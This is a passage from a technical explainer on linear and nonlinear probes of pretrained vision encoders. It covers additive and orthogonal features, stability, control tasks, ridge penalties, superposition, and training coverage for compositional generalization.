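Low accuracy in this test can come from the classification rule even when the features are additive. Suppose that small, medium and large lie at equal distances along a line. After centring, the vector for medium is zero, so a plain dot product with it is always zero and medium can never have the single highest score. An ordinary linear probe avoids this problem by learning a separate offset for each value.

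### Why right angles matter for an ordinary probe

Solving for the vectors uses additivity directly. An ordinary probe only fits a boundary between the training cells, and it can learn the wrong one even when the features are additive.

If both blue cells of the original rectangle move three units to the right, the blue square is at (4, 4) and the blue circle at (8, 4), while the red square stays at (1, 1) and the red circle at (5, 1). The features are still additive, since changing red to blue adds (3, 3) for either shape. Color and shape also remain decodable.

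With the red circle held out again, the maximum-margin boundary for colour is now x + y = 5, halfway between the red square and the blue square. For the red circle, x + y = 6, so the colour probe classifies it as blue. The shape boundary is x = 6, so the shape probe classifies it as a square. The recovery procedure still gives the missing cell's exact position, (1, 1) − (4, 4) + (8, 4) = (5, 1). The ordinary probes fail because the colour change and the shape change are no longer at right angles, so going from blue to red also means going part of the way from circle to square.

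In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues prove a result in the opposite direction. Under the following conditions, the features must be additive, and the change between the two values of one concept must be at right angles to the corresponding change for every other concept:

- Every concept has exactly two values, and each combination has a single feature vector.
- The encoder is fixed, and the probe for each concept is linear.
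- Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains each probe, in the limit where it reaches the maximum-margin boundary.
- The experimenter may pick any training set of a certain kind. With c concepts, this can mean any set of 2^(c−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Or it can mean any "cross", which consists of one central combination and the c combinations that differ from it in a single concept.
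- Whichever of these sets the experimenter picks, the trained probes classify every combination correctly.
- Probes trained on different sets give every image the same probabilities. Uselis and colleagues call this *stability*.

With six concepts, there are 64 combinations, and the training sets contain either 33 of them or 7.

The proof is easiest to follow with crosses. A cross centred on a blue combination has only one red member, which must lie exactly on the edge of the margin, where by convention red scores +1 and blue −1. Every combination is the only member of its colour in some cross, and stability makes the colour probe the same for all the crosses. So every red combination scores exactly +1 for colour and every blue one exactly −1, whatever their other properties.

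Next, let p be a red combination and q the blue one that matches it in everything else. The shortest segment from the blue training points to the red ones is 2w/‖w‖², where w is the probe's weight vector. In the cross centred on q, this segment runs from the nearest blue point, which could be a weighted average of several combinations, to p. In the cross centred on p, it runs from q to the nearest weighted average of red combinations. Both segments are the same vector, so the two averages add up to p + q.

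If p and q are both squares and squares score +1 for shape, the shape scores of the two averages must add up to 2. A circle in either average would pull the total below 2, so neither contains one. The same reasoning rules out every other change, so the blue average contains only q and the red average contains only p. Therefore p − q = 2w/‖w‖² for every such pair. Changing blue to red always adds the same vector, so the features are additive. Changing the shape never alters the colour score, so the shape change is at right angles to w.

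Scoring ±1 is an idealization. When a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent makes the weights grow without bound while their direction converges, and the probabilities approach 0 and 1. The proof therefore requires stability of probes rescaled to score ±1, which is a stricter condition than equal probabilities in the limit of infinite training.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse. In the two-valued setting, additive features with right angles between concepts guarantee that probes trained on any of these sets classify every combination correctly and agree with one another. Just over half of the combinations is enough because the combinations form 2^(c−1) pairs that differ only in colour. A training set with more than 2^(c−1) combinations must therefore contain both members of at least one pair, and the difference between their features gives the right direction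 for the colour probe. For concepts with more than two values, additive features still allow good probes, but Uselis and colleagues don't prove that ordinary training will find them.

### How far the title outruns the theorem

The title of the 2026 paper *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* is true under the paper's definition of "compositional generalization", which includes stability. Most readers would take the phrase to mean accuracy on new combinations, and the title is wrong in that sense.

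Sliding the rectangle's blue cells one unit to the right, instead of three, gives a counterexample. Maximum-margin probes trained on any three of the four cells classify all four correctly, but the angle between the colour change and the shape change is about 72 degrees rather than 90. Only stability fails, because the colour boundary is horizontal when the red square is left out of training and slanted when the red circle is left out.

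Additivity isn't necessary for accuracy either. If one corner of the original rectangle moves slightly, the sums no longer hold, but every cell stays on the same side of each boundary. In an appendix, Uselis and colleagues give examples of layouts that linear probes classify perfectly even though a sum of vectors describes them poorly. They add that such layouts remain possible with more values per concept.

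Stability is still a reasonable goal. If a probe's confidence that an animal is a cat depends on which backgrounds were in its training set, its correct answers may be fragile. But exact agreement on every image is a very strong requirement, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealization that may hold only approximately in practice.

The result also requires perfect accuracy, so it doesn't apply to an encoder whose probes are right 90% of the time. It covers only linear probes. Uselis and colleagues treat a nonlinear probe's fixed hidden layers as part of the encoder, so the last hidden layer must be additive, but the encoder's own features need not be. The proof is not specific to vision.

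In a lay summary for the conference, Uselis and colleagues write that a model that generalizes correctly has "essentially no choice" about its geometry, without mentioning stability. A closely related abstract, *Necessary Conditions for Compositional Generalization of Embedding Models*, makes a more careful claim, limiting the analysis to standard training with linear classification heads and deriving the geometry from a stated set of requirements.

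### How many dimensions the concepts need

The 2026 paper also shows that if linear probes can read c concepts correctly on every combination, the number of features d must be at least c, however many values each concept has.

To see why, we can take two values of each concept. The probes then define c flat boundaries, one per concept. These must divide the feature space into at least 2ᶜ regions to separate all the combinations. In d dimensions, c boundaries create at most C(c, 0) + C(c, 1) + … + C(c, d) regions, where C(c, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from c. This is less than 2ᶜ whenever d < c. For example, three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts have eight combinations.

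The bound is tight, because an encoder could number the values of each concept and store the number in one feature per concept. If the i-th feature is zᵢ, a probe that scores value j as 2j·zᵢ − j² always gives the correct value the highest score. Ten features could then represent all 10 billion combinations of ten concepts with ten values each. This layout puts all the values of a concept on one line, which violates the independence condition of the 2025 proposition. Its features are still additive and linear probes read them perfectly, so independence is sufficient but not necessary.

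Ordinary training may need more dimensions than the minimum. Uselis and colleagues optimized feature vectors and probes together, without images, to find the smallest d that allowed 99% accuracy per concept. It was usually close to c with a softmax loss like CLIP's, and often around 2c with separate yes-or-no decisions like SigLIP's. A mid-sized encoder has 768 features, far more than either figure for the few concepts in these datasets, so a failure on them is unlikely to come from a lack of dimensions.

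Pretrained encoders seem to store some concepts compactly. For size in dSprites, one direction captured at least 95% of the variation among the six recovered vectors. The ten vertical positions in MPI3D needed four directions. Concepts without a natural order, such as the kind of animal, generally needed more.

### How additive the pretrained encoders are

No real encoder is exactly additive, so Uselis and colleagues measured how close each one comes. Trager and colleagues had shown that the best additive fit needs only averages. The vector for red is the mean of all the red combinations minus the mean of everything. The quality of the fit is

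R² = 1 − (squared error of the additive fit) / (squared distance of the features from their mean),

with both quantities summed over all images. A value of 1 means that the features are exactly additive.

R² can be misleadingly high. In the example with the red circle at (5, 3), the best additive fit misses each cell by only half a unit and R² is 0.95, but the colour probe still gets the held-out cell wrong. R² is high partly because the wide horizontal spread dominates the total variance. Uselis and colleagues counter this by *whitening* the features, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. In one of their illustrations, R² is 0.991 even though the features carry no information about one of two concepts, and whitening lowers it to 0.564.

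Before computing R², they also projected the features onto the directions that the probes use. An encoder represents much besides the labelled concepts, and the projection removes whatever the probes don't use.

The pretrained encoders had a projected and whitened R² of about 0.4 to 0.6 on PUG-Animal, dSprites and MPI3D. The randomly initialized baseline scored 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the dataset, and every pretrained encoder beat it on every dataset. Pretraining thus makes features more additive, but a sum of vectors still leaves roughly half of the variance unexplained.

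To check for right angles, Uselis and colleagues averaged the absolute cosine between the centred vectors of two concepts over all pairs of values. A cosine of 0 means the vectors are at right angles, and 1 means they lie along the same line. The average across concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12 for pretrained encoders and 0.32 for the baseline. They computed this on the original features, without the projection, so it doesn't depend on any probe.

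Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, their expected absolute cosine is about 0.03, so the concepts in pretrained encoders overlap several times more than random directions would. Training clearly reduces this overlap, though, because concepts overlap much more in an untrained network. It is harder to judge how much the remaining overlap matters. The untrained baseline's cosine of 0.32 is the same as in the example with the blue cells moved by one unit, where the probes made no errors.

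Within a concept, the average was higher, about 0.53 to 0.55. The theorem doesn't require right angles there, and centring raises the average because vectors that sum to zero have to point away from each other. Three equally spaced vectors, for example, have an absolute cosine of 0.5. The comparison with the untrained network is therefore more informative than the gap between the two averages.

### The same probes on both axes

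The correlation between R² and accuracy on unseen combinations is the main empirical evidence linking additivity to generalization. The projection weakens this evidence because the probes being scored for accuracy also select the part of the features used to compute R².

An extreme case shows how R² and accuracy can become linked. Suppose that every probe gives one fixed score when its value is present and another when it isn't. Uselis and colleagues prove that some set of additive features would then produce exactly the same scores as the real ones. Features with identical scores on all the probes have identical projections onto the probes' directions, so the projected features are additive and R² is 1, whatever structure the projection discards. Clean probe scores therefore produce a high R² by algebra alone, and they also produce high accuracy. Noisy, poorly fitted probes can lower both.

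One of the paper's results confirms that R² depends on the probes. R² rose when the probes trained on a larger share of the combinations. The encoders were frozen, so a measure of the features alone could not have changed.

As one control, Uselis and colleagues tested an untrained network. It had low R² and low accuracy, so the procedure doesn't produce high values from just any features of that size. But this control doesn't separate the two explanations, because an encoder with poor features would also yield poor probes. Varying the training share changed R² but preserved the ranking of the encoders, so the correlation isn't due to one particular split.

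The most useful control replaced the trained probes with text vectors, and the correlation still appeared. Nobody fitted these vectors to the test images, so overfitted probes can't explain the result. But the same text vectors determine both the projection and the accuracy, so a text network that matches its image network well could raise both.

As another control, Uselis and colleagues examined the variance that the additive fit leaves unexplained. They found it spread over many directions and concluded that it has no particular structure. But whitening makes this spread hard to avoid, because it gives every direction a total variance of 1, and on a complete grid the unexplained part of any direction can't exceed that total. If half of the variance is unexplained on average, no direction can have more than twice the average unexplained variance. Systematic interactions between concepts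 could therefore still be present, spread over many directions.

An R² computed without the projection would be more independent evidence. The 2025 paper reports one for networks trained from scratch. It exceeded 0.8 only when training covered more than about three quarters of the combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations was then above 90% on most datasets. But greater coverage could have raised R² and accuracy separately. Uselis and colleagues did not compute this R² for pretrained encoders, because features that also represent many other things would be hard to compare with a sum of two vectors.

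## How the probe's capacity changes the answer

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as the features. With enough labels and enough *capacity* (the range of rules it can fit), a probe could learn to classify colours from almost any features, even raw pixels, as a network trained from scratch does. High accuracy would then reflect the probe's learning. A linear probe can learn much less, but it can also miss what an encoder represents. Suppose one feature is 0 for blue objects and either −1 or +1 for red ones. No single threshold separates the colours, so a linear probe fails. A probe with two hidden units can compute the feature's distance from zero and so classify every object correctly.

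### Random labels as a control

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control for this problem. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, a language model. They then randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the probes again on those tags. If "cat" was assigned "adverb", every "cat" in the training and test sentences counted as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help in this *control task*, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

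| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so its tiny advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorizing. Very small hidden layers made MLP probes more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences and using weight decay, which penalizes large weights, could also help. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not help consistently.

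In a grid of colours and shapes, a cell can take the place of a word. The experimenter gives each cell a random colour label, trains the probe on some images from every cell and tests it on other images from the same cells. With two colours and two shapes, there are 16 ways to label the four cells. If the features are additive, with the four cells at the corners of a rectangle, a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions give red squares and blue circles one label and the remaining cells the other. Additivity makes the probe's scores on each diagonal of the grid add up to the same total, so the scores on one diagonal can't both be above the threshold while those on the other are both below it.

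In those two cases the probe gets at most three of the four cells right, and its accuracy over all 16 labellings averages 96.9%. A probe that classifies the real colours perfectly therefore has a selectivity of 3.1 points. On an encoder with a separate output for each combination, a linear probe can fit all 16 labellings, so its selectivity is zero.

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) gave each word a random tag and trained probes to predict the tags from GPT-2 and from a copy with random weights. An MLP probe reached 69.6% accuracy with the trained model and 45.7% with the untrained one, while a linear probe reached 48.8% and 35.8%. Since the same kind of probe did better with the trained model, accuracy on random tags depends on the features as well as on how much the probe can memorize. Training probably makes words easier to tell apart, which also makes them easier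 to memorize, so low selectivity can be a sign of rich features as well as of an overpowered probe.

Control tasks can contradict the comparison with an untrained network. Li and colleagues also tested a method without a separate probe, in which a learned string of vectors steers GPT-2 into giving the answer. This method had lower selectivity than both probes, which would mean that it learns the most on its own. But with an untrained GPT-2, its accuracy on the real tags was only 13%, compared with 39% for the linear probe and 48% for the MLP, which suggests that it learns the least.

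Selectivity is still a standard check, and the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one. Some recent versions leave out the repetition that makes the control work. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffles labels to check probes on a vision-language model, and *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each visual question a random answer. Both treat low accuracy on the random labels as support for their probes. But if every image or question has its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new ones, however much it has memorized. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes a language model's internal states at successive positions in its reasoning, avoids this problem in one of its controls by giving all the states at a position the same random label. Positions recur in the test data, so a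 probe can memorize their labels, as it could with cells.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property T and the features R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the features, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With three equally common colours, H(T) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A clear picture of one object leaves no doubt about its colour, so the pixels carry all 1.58 bits. An encoder computes its features from the pixels, so the features can't carry more information about the colour than the pixels do, a limit called the data-processing inequality. If the encoder loses none of that information, its features also carry all 1.58 bits, even if it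 is untrained.

If a probe is meant to measure information, pretraining can't add to what the image already contains, and a weak probe underestimates the amount. Belinkov notes that Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most complex probe. They also proposed an alternative to control tasks, which is to apply a function to the features and measure how much information disappears. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz showed, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), that this criterion and selectivity are almost equivalent.

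*Conditional probing* (2021) accepts the inequality but denies that probes should estimate mutual information. It uses a measure that depends on a chosen family V of probes:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V is the lowest average prediction loss that any probe in the family can reach. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) adopts the same measure. If V contains only linear probes, an encoder can raise I_V by turning pixels into features from which a weighted sum can read the colour. Choosing V then amounts to a hypothesis about how the features encode a property. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) supports this view from another direction. For an observer who has only a limited number of examples, processing can make data more informative, and the data-processing inequality no longer holds.

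This reply seems right for frozen encoders, because people use them to make properties easier to read. The advice to use the most complex probe also fails for a reason specific to unseen combinations. A probe with unlimited capacity can classify every colour correctly in the training cells and still give any answer for red circles. Many rules therefore fit the training data equally well, and the result depends on which one the probe learns. A linear probe uses the same direction for red whatever the shape, while the rule an MLP probe learns depends on its size, its starting weights and how long it trains.

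One compromise is to report the probe's complexity along with its accuracy. Belinkov describes a method by Voita and Titov that counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features, so a complicated rule takes more bits than a simple one. For a grid, a simpler option is to report the accuracy of both a linear probe and one or more MLPs. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) made this comparison for language and vision-language models. Nonlinear probes raised the accuracy but didn't change the conclusions, so the study used linear probes for its main experiments.

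### What unseen combinations control for

Memorizing the training cells can't help a probe on cells that are missing from training. If an experimenter gave those cells random labels too, every probe would be right about 1/n of the time, where n is the number of possible labels. Selectivity would then equal accuracy on the real labels minus the same constant for every probe, so computing it would add no information.

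*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues similarly that, for language models, control tasks are unnecessary when the test words never appear in training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that a control probe can't predict the labels of unseen items. Memorization is common enough for this to matter. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 MLP probes had the correct answer among their ten best guesses at least 95% of the time on training data. On test data, 165 of them did so at least half of the time, and the other 426 did so less than 10% of the time.

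Testing on unseen combinations is therefore a good control against memorizing the training combinations. But a flexible probe trained on many combinations can also learn the rule that separates colour from shape, and that rule works on new combinations. As an extreme example, the ResNet-50 that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch amounts to a huge probe on an encoder that passes the pixels through unchanged. It scored about 80% on unseen FunnySprites combinations at the highest coverage, but that doesn't show that raw pixels store a sprite's properties as separate parts.

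Networks trained from scratch with wide coverage also developed nearly additive features in their last layer. An MLP probe could do the same in its hidden layers, even if the encoder's features are not additive. Its success on unseen combinations would then show that the encoder preserved the two concepts, but not that it separated them.

### Linear and two-layer probes on FunnySprites

Uselis and colleagues published accuracies for both a linear probe and a two-layer MLP on one dataset, FunnySprites. On DINOv2's 1,024 features, the linear probe has 28,700 parameters and the MLP has about 800,000. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy on unseen combinations, first for the linear probe and then for the MLP.

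| Encoder | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |

Averaged over the four encoders, the MLP's advantage over the linear probe rises from 2 points at 25% coverage to 8 points at 93%. At the highest coverage, the MLP removes almost two thirds of the linear probe's errors on DINOv2 and a third of those on CLIP. But on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the MLP is 4 points behind at 25% coverage. With few combinations in training, a more flexible probe also has more ways to exploit the correlation between the two concepts.

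The choice of probe also affects comparisons between encoders. At 93% coverage, the ImageNet ResNet-50 beats CLIP 79% to 76% with linear probes, but CLIP wins 84% to 82% with MLPs. The DINO ResNet-50 leads the ImageNet one by ten points with MLPs but only one with linear probes, so a linear probe can use very little of what DINO's training preserved about these sprites.

Uselis and colleagues conclude that some information about the combinations is not linearly accessible. They also suggest that the smaller gaps for CLIP and the ImageNet ResNet-50 indicate more linearly separable features. This is doubtful for CLIP, whose gap at 93% coverage is 8 points, about the same as DINOv2's 9. CLIP's linear probe also has the lowest accuracy of the four at that coverage, and a gap can be small because both probes are inaccurate.

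The table fits two explanations for why the gap grows with coverage. The encoders may already separate the two concepts, but along curves that a linear probe can't fit. An MLP would need many combinations to fit these curves, so its advantage would appear only gradually. Or the encoders may leave the concepts entangled, and the MLP may learn to separate them once it has trained on enough combinations, much as the ResNet-50 does from pixels.

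The number of training images may contribute as well. If every cell supplies equally many images, higher coverage means more data, which tends to benefit flexible probes more. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) found a pattern of this kind in language models. With 565 examples, a two-layer MLP scored lower than a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384 examples from another dataset, it scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Coverage may also matter for reasons that have nothing to do with the probe's capacity.)

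One could separate the encoder's contribution from the probe's by training both probes on DINOv2 and on an untrained copy, at all four levels of coverage, with the same number of images each time. If the gap grew just as much on the untrained copy, the MLP would probably be learning to separate the concepts by itself. If it grew only on the trained encoder, pretraining must have supplied something the MLP can use.

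Even then, much of the result might come from what the MLP itself learned. To test this, the experimenter could train its hidden layers on one set of sprites, freeze them, and fit only a new linear output layer to a grid of different sprites. The hidden layers should help much more with the new sprites if they had learned to straighten out a general curve in the encoder's features than if they had learned to tell 14 particular outlines apart.

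Both probes should also train on all 196 combinations, to show how many of their errors come from poor decodability.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) includes a similar comparison for CLIP's text network. On a measure of spatial information, an MLP probe scored 0.214 in an early layer and 0.218 on a bag of words, which records only which words occur. CLIP's processing up to that layer had therefore added nothing that this probe could use. A linear probe scored 0.359 on the bag of words, so a more flexible probe doesn't always score higher.

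Extra capacity sometimes makes little difference. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) reports that linear probes on frozen DINOv3 features become less accurate for the most intense cases in a physical benchmark. Neither a two-layer MLP nor a small transformer removed this drop, which makes it more likely that the features distinguish those cases poorly. The result covers only these probe designs. Probes that multiply pairs of features or weight the patch tokens by attention can fit other rules, which matter mainly in scenes with several objects.

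### The ridge penalty

Two linear probes with the same number of weights can also differ in capacity, because training often penalizes large weights. Ridge regression is a linear probe for properties that are numbers, such as position. It minimizes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the true value for image i, zᵢ is the image's features, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A larger α pushes the probe towards smaller weights and so narrows the range of rules it can fit.

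Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fitted ridge probes to a mid-sized DINOv3 encoder and to a randomly initialized baseline. The probes predicted the 12 position coordinates of four people and two animals in computer-drawn scenes. Kutluozen and colleagues scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in position that a probe predicts on new images. They first fixed the ridge penalty, α, at 1 and later chose it separately for each encoder by cross-validation on the training images.

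| DINOv3 encoder | R² with α = 1 | R² with tuned α |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Untrained | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Pretraining seems to add 0.55 to R² under the fixed penalty, but it adds 0.25 under the tuned penalty. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore came from the fixed penalty, a setting that looks the same for both encoders.

The cause is the scale of the features. In these experiments, the total variance of untrained features was 14 to 29 times smaller than that of pretrained ones. A probe needs larger weights to make the same predictions from smaller features, and larger weights incur a larger penalty. For a single feature with mean zero, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalized weight by S/(S + α), where S is the sum of the squared feature values and α is the penalty strength. If S = 10 and α = 1, the probe keeps 91% of the weight. If the feature has 20 times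 less variance but carries the same information, S = 0.5 and the probe keeps only 33%.

Weight decay causes the same problem for classification probes, so a fair comparison has to tune it for each encoder. To test new combinations, the experimenter should also tune it on whole cells held out from the training set. New images from cells the probe was trained on still contain the correlation between colour and shape, so tuning on them favours a penalty that lets the probe exploit it.

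Kutluozen and colleagues also tested unseen combinations, using tuned penalties. In each of three datasets, they took the two properties with the most values and held out half of their combinations in a checkerboard pattern. Each cell of the table gives R² on the held-out half, first for the pretrained encoder and then for its untrained copy.

| Dataset | DINOv3 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.17 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
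| 3D Shapes | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.51 |

On 3D Shapes, the untrained networks did slightly better than the trained ones, so a linear probe's near-perfect score on new combinations there is no evidence that pretraining taught the encoder anything. The images are so simple that when Kutluozen and colleagues shrank them to 32 × 32, a linear probe on the raw pixels reached an R² of 0.998. In theory, a linear probe can also read almost any smooth property from a wide enough random network. The trained networks' clear advantage on dSprites and MPI3D is better evidence that pretraining taught them something, because the untrained copies were tested with the same kind of probe on the same held-out combinations.

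### More concepts than dimensions

Restricting a probe to linear rules has a drawback under superposition, when an encoder represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Superposition can work because a single picture contains only a few of the concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write the features as y = Wz, where each entry of z is the strength of one concept in the picture and each column of W is the corresponding concept's direction in feature space.

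Suppose an encoder represents three concepts with two features, with stripes along (1, 0), grass along (0, 1) and water along (−1, −1). Each concept's strength ranges from 0 to 1, and no picture contains all three. The training pictures combine stripes with grass, or grass with water, and the probe must detect stripes stronger than 0.5. In pictures of stripes and grass, the first feature equals the strength of the stripes. In pictures of grass and water, it is never above zero. A linear probe that checks whether the first feature exceeds 0.5 is therefore right on every training picture.

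In the held-out pictures of stripes and water, the first feature is the strength of the stripes minus that of the water. With stripes at 0.9 and water at 0.6, the features are (0.3, −0.6), and the probe misses the stripes. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses the stripes in three quarters of the held-out pictures where the stripes are stronger than 0.5.

The features still determine the answer, because only water can make the second feature negative, and the only mixture of at most two concepts that gives (0.3, −0.6) is stripes at 0.9 and water at 0.6. Finding this mixture takes a search, which a weighted sum can't perform. The linear probe fails here even though the features are an exact sum of concept vectors, because three vectors in two dimensions can't be linearly independent.

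Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 present at once, would need about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. These estimates leave out constant factors, but a large vision transformer has 1,024 dimensions, far fewer than the linear estimate.

The simulations compared different methods using 50 to 10,000 concepts. Each example had a limited number of active concepts, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a matrix mixed these strengths into fewer features than there were concepts. The training data left out certain combinations of active concepts. The task was again to decide whether one concept's strength exceeded 0.5.

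One method was a linear probe on the features. Another was *sparse coding*, which searches separately for each example for the strengths h that minimize

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The squared term makes h reproduce the features, and the λ term, which sums the absolute strengths, keeps most strengths at zero. A linear classifier then takes h as input instead of y.

When sparse coding used the true W, it was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations, whatever the number of concepts. Nobody knows the true W of a real encoder, so learning W from the data is the more relevant case. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned W was still more accurate than the linear probe, at 92% versus 83%. With thousands of concepts, it learned poor directions and was less accurate than the linear probe.

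Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that learn the directions and estimate their strengths in a single pass. These had no consistent advantage over the linear probe. Re-estimating the strengths with sparse coding, using the autoencoders' directions, helped little, so the main problem was that the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions.

The simulations show that a linear probe can do well on familiar combinations and worse on new ones, even when the features contain all the necessary information. They don't show how often this happens in CLIP or DINO. The tests on real models used two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, on ordinary text classification with no withheld combinations. On Gemma, sparse coding did barely better than the linear probe, averaging 95.8% compared with 95.6%.

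Superposition, where concepts have overlapping directions in the features, could explain the MLP's advantage on FunnySprites, because it can keep a linear probe from isolating a concept that the features hold. DINOv2's 1,024 features have enough room to give each of the grid's 28 concept values a separate direction. But the encoder also has to represent everything else it learned in pretraining, and that training did little to encourage separate directions for abstract outlines.

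## How the choice of training data changes the answer

Even a well-chosen probe can learn only the distinctions present in its training pictures. With three colours, three shapes and k = 1, every training picture might show a red square, a blue circle or a green triangle. A colour probe could then score 100% in training by responding only to shape, labelling squares "red", circles "blue" and triangles "green". The same probe would score 0% on unseen combinations, where random guessing would score 33%, because it would label a red circle "blue", for example.

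A score that far below guessing points to a shortcut in the training data. A probe can learn this kind of shortcut even when the features are ideal, so the score doesn't show that colour is missing from them. In the original rectangle of additive features, red squares were at (1, 1), red circles at (5, 1), blue squares at (1, 4) and blue circles at (5, 4). If we train only on red squares and blue circles, the maximum-margin boundary is 4x + 3y = 19.5. The value of 4x + 3y is 23 for the red circle, which puts it on the blue circle's side, and 16 for the blue square, which puts it on the red square's side. The shape probe is therefore right on both unseen combinations and the colour probe is wrong on both, because changing the shape moves the features by four units and changing the colour moves them by only three.

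With k = 1, the colour labels and the shape labels divide the training pictures in the same way. Two linear probes with the same training procedure therefore learn the same boundaries with different labels, and together they always predict a pair from the training set. On an unseen combination, at most one of the two predictions can be right, so average accuracy can't exceed 50% and joint accuracy is zero, whatever the encoder.

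### Images, partners, values and coverage

"More training data" could mean more images of each combination, more partners for each value (k), more values for each concept (n), or a larger share of the grid (k/n). These quantities are easy to confuse because changing one usually changes another. The last column of the table gives the highest training accuracy a colour probe can reach using only shape, which is 1/k because each shape appears with k colours equally often. Such a probe always scores zero on unseen combinations.

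| n | k | Coverage | Training combinations | Unseen combinations | Colour accuracy from shape alone, in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 3 | 6 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| 14 | 7 | 50% | 98 | 98 | 14% |
| 14 | 13 | 93% | 182 | 14 | 8% |

Uselis and colleagues (2025) varied the number of images used to train ResNet-50s from scratch, with n = 3 and k = 1. They used 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images from 3D Shapes and Coloured MNIST, and up to 120,000 from dSprites and FunnySprites. Even with four times as many images, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

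This is weaker evidence than it looks, because k = 1 leaves little room for improvement. The 50% limit doesn't strictly apply to a network trained from scratch, since its two output layers start from different random weights, but nothing in the labels trains those layers to differ. A drop of about 50 points was therefore to be expected with any number of images. A repeat on MPI3D with k = 2 is more informative because its training set contains evidence against the shortcut, and more images again brought no improvement. Extra pictures of a red square show it in new positions and at new angles, but they don't help a network tell whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape.

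Training on more values improved accuracy on unseen combinations. In one experiment, Uselis and colleagues increased n while keeping the number of images fixed and leaving out one partner per value. Accuracy rose, but so did k and the coverage, which is 67% for n = 3 and 93% for n = 14. When they varied n with k fixed, accuracy still rose on all four datasets they report. This is more surprising, because coverage then falls (with k = 2, from 67% for three values to 20% for ten) and a random guess is less likely to be right. One possible reason is that there are more training combinations to memorize (20 instead of 6), while the rule for recognizing any one colour stays the same.

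Pairing each concept value with more values of the other concepts during training also helped. Networks trained from scratch on less than about 10% of the combinations did no better than guessing on the rest. Even a new probe trained on all combinations predicted the concepts from these networks' features with less than 80% accuracy, so the features themselves were poor.

A frozen encoder's features can't deteriorate in this way, and k affects only the probe. On FunnySprites, training linear probes on half of the combinations instead of a quarter raised their accuracy by about 10 points, averaged over the four pretrained encoders. Going from half to 93% added only about 9 more.

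In the 2026 follow-up by Uselis and colleagues, coverage ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%, but the two extremes test different abilities. A training set with 0.1% of PUG-Animal has 39 images, so at least 29 of the 68 animals don't appear in it. No probe could learn to name those animals, so the test mixes unseen values with unseen combinations. At 90% coverage, the chance that a test image's pairing of animal and background is absent from training is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million, so only the exact combination of animal, background, size and texture is new.

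### Which combinations to leave out

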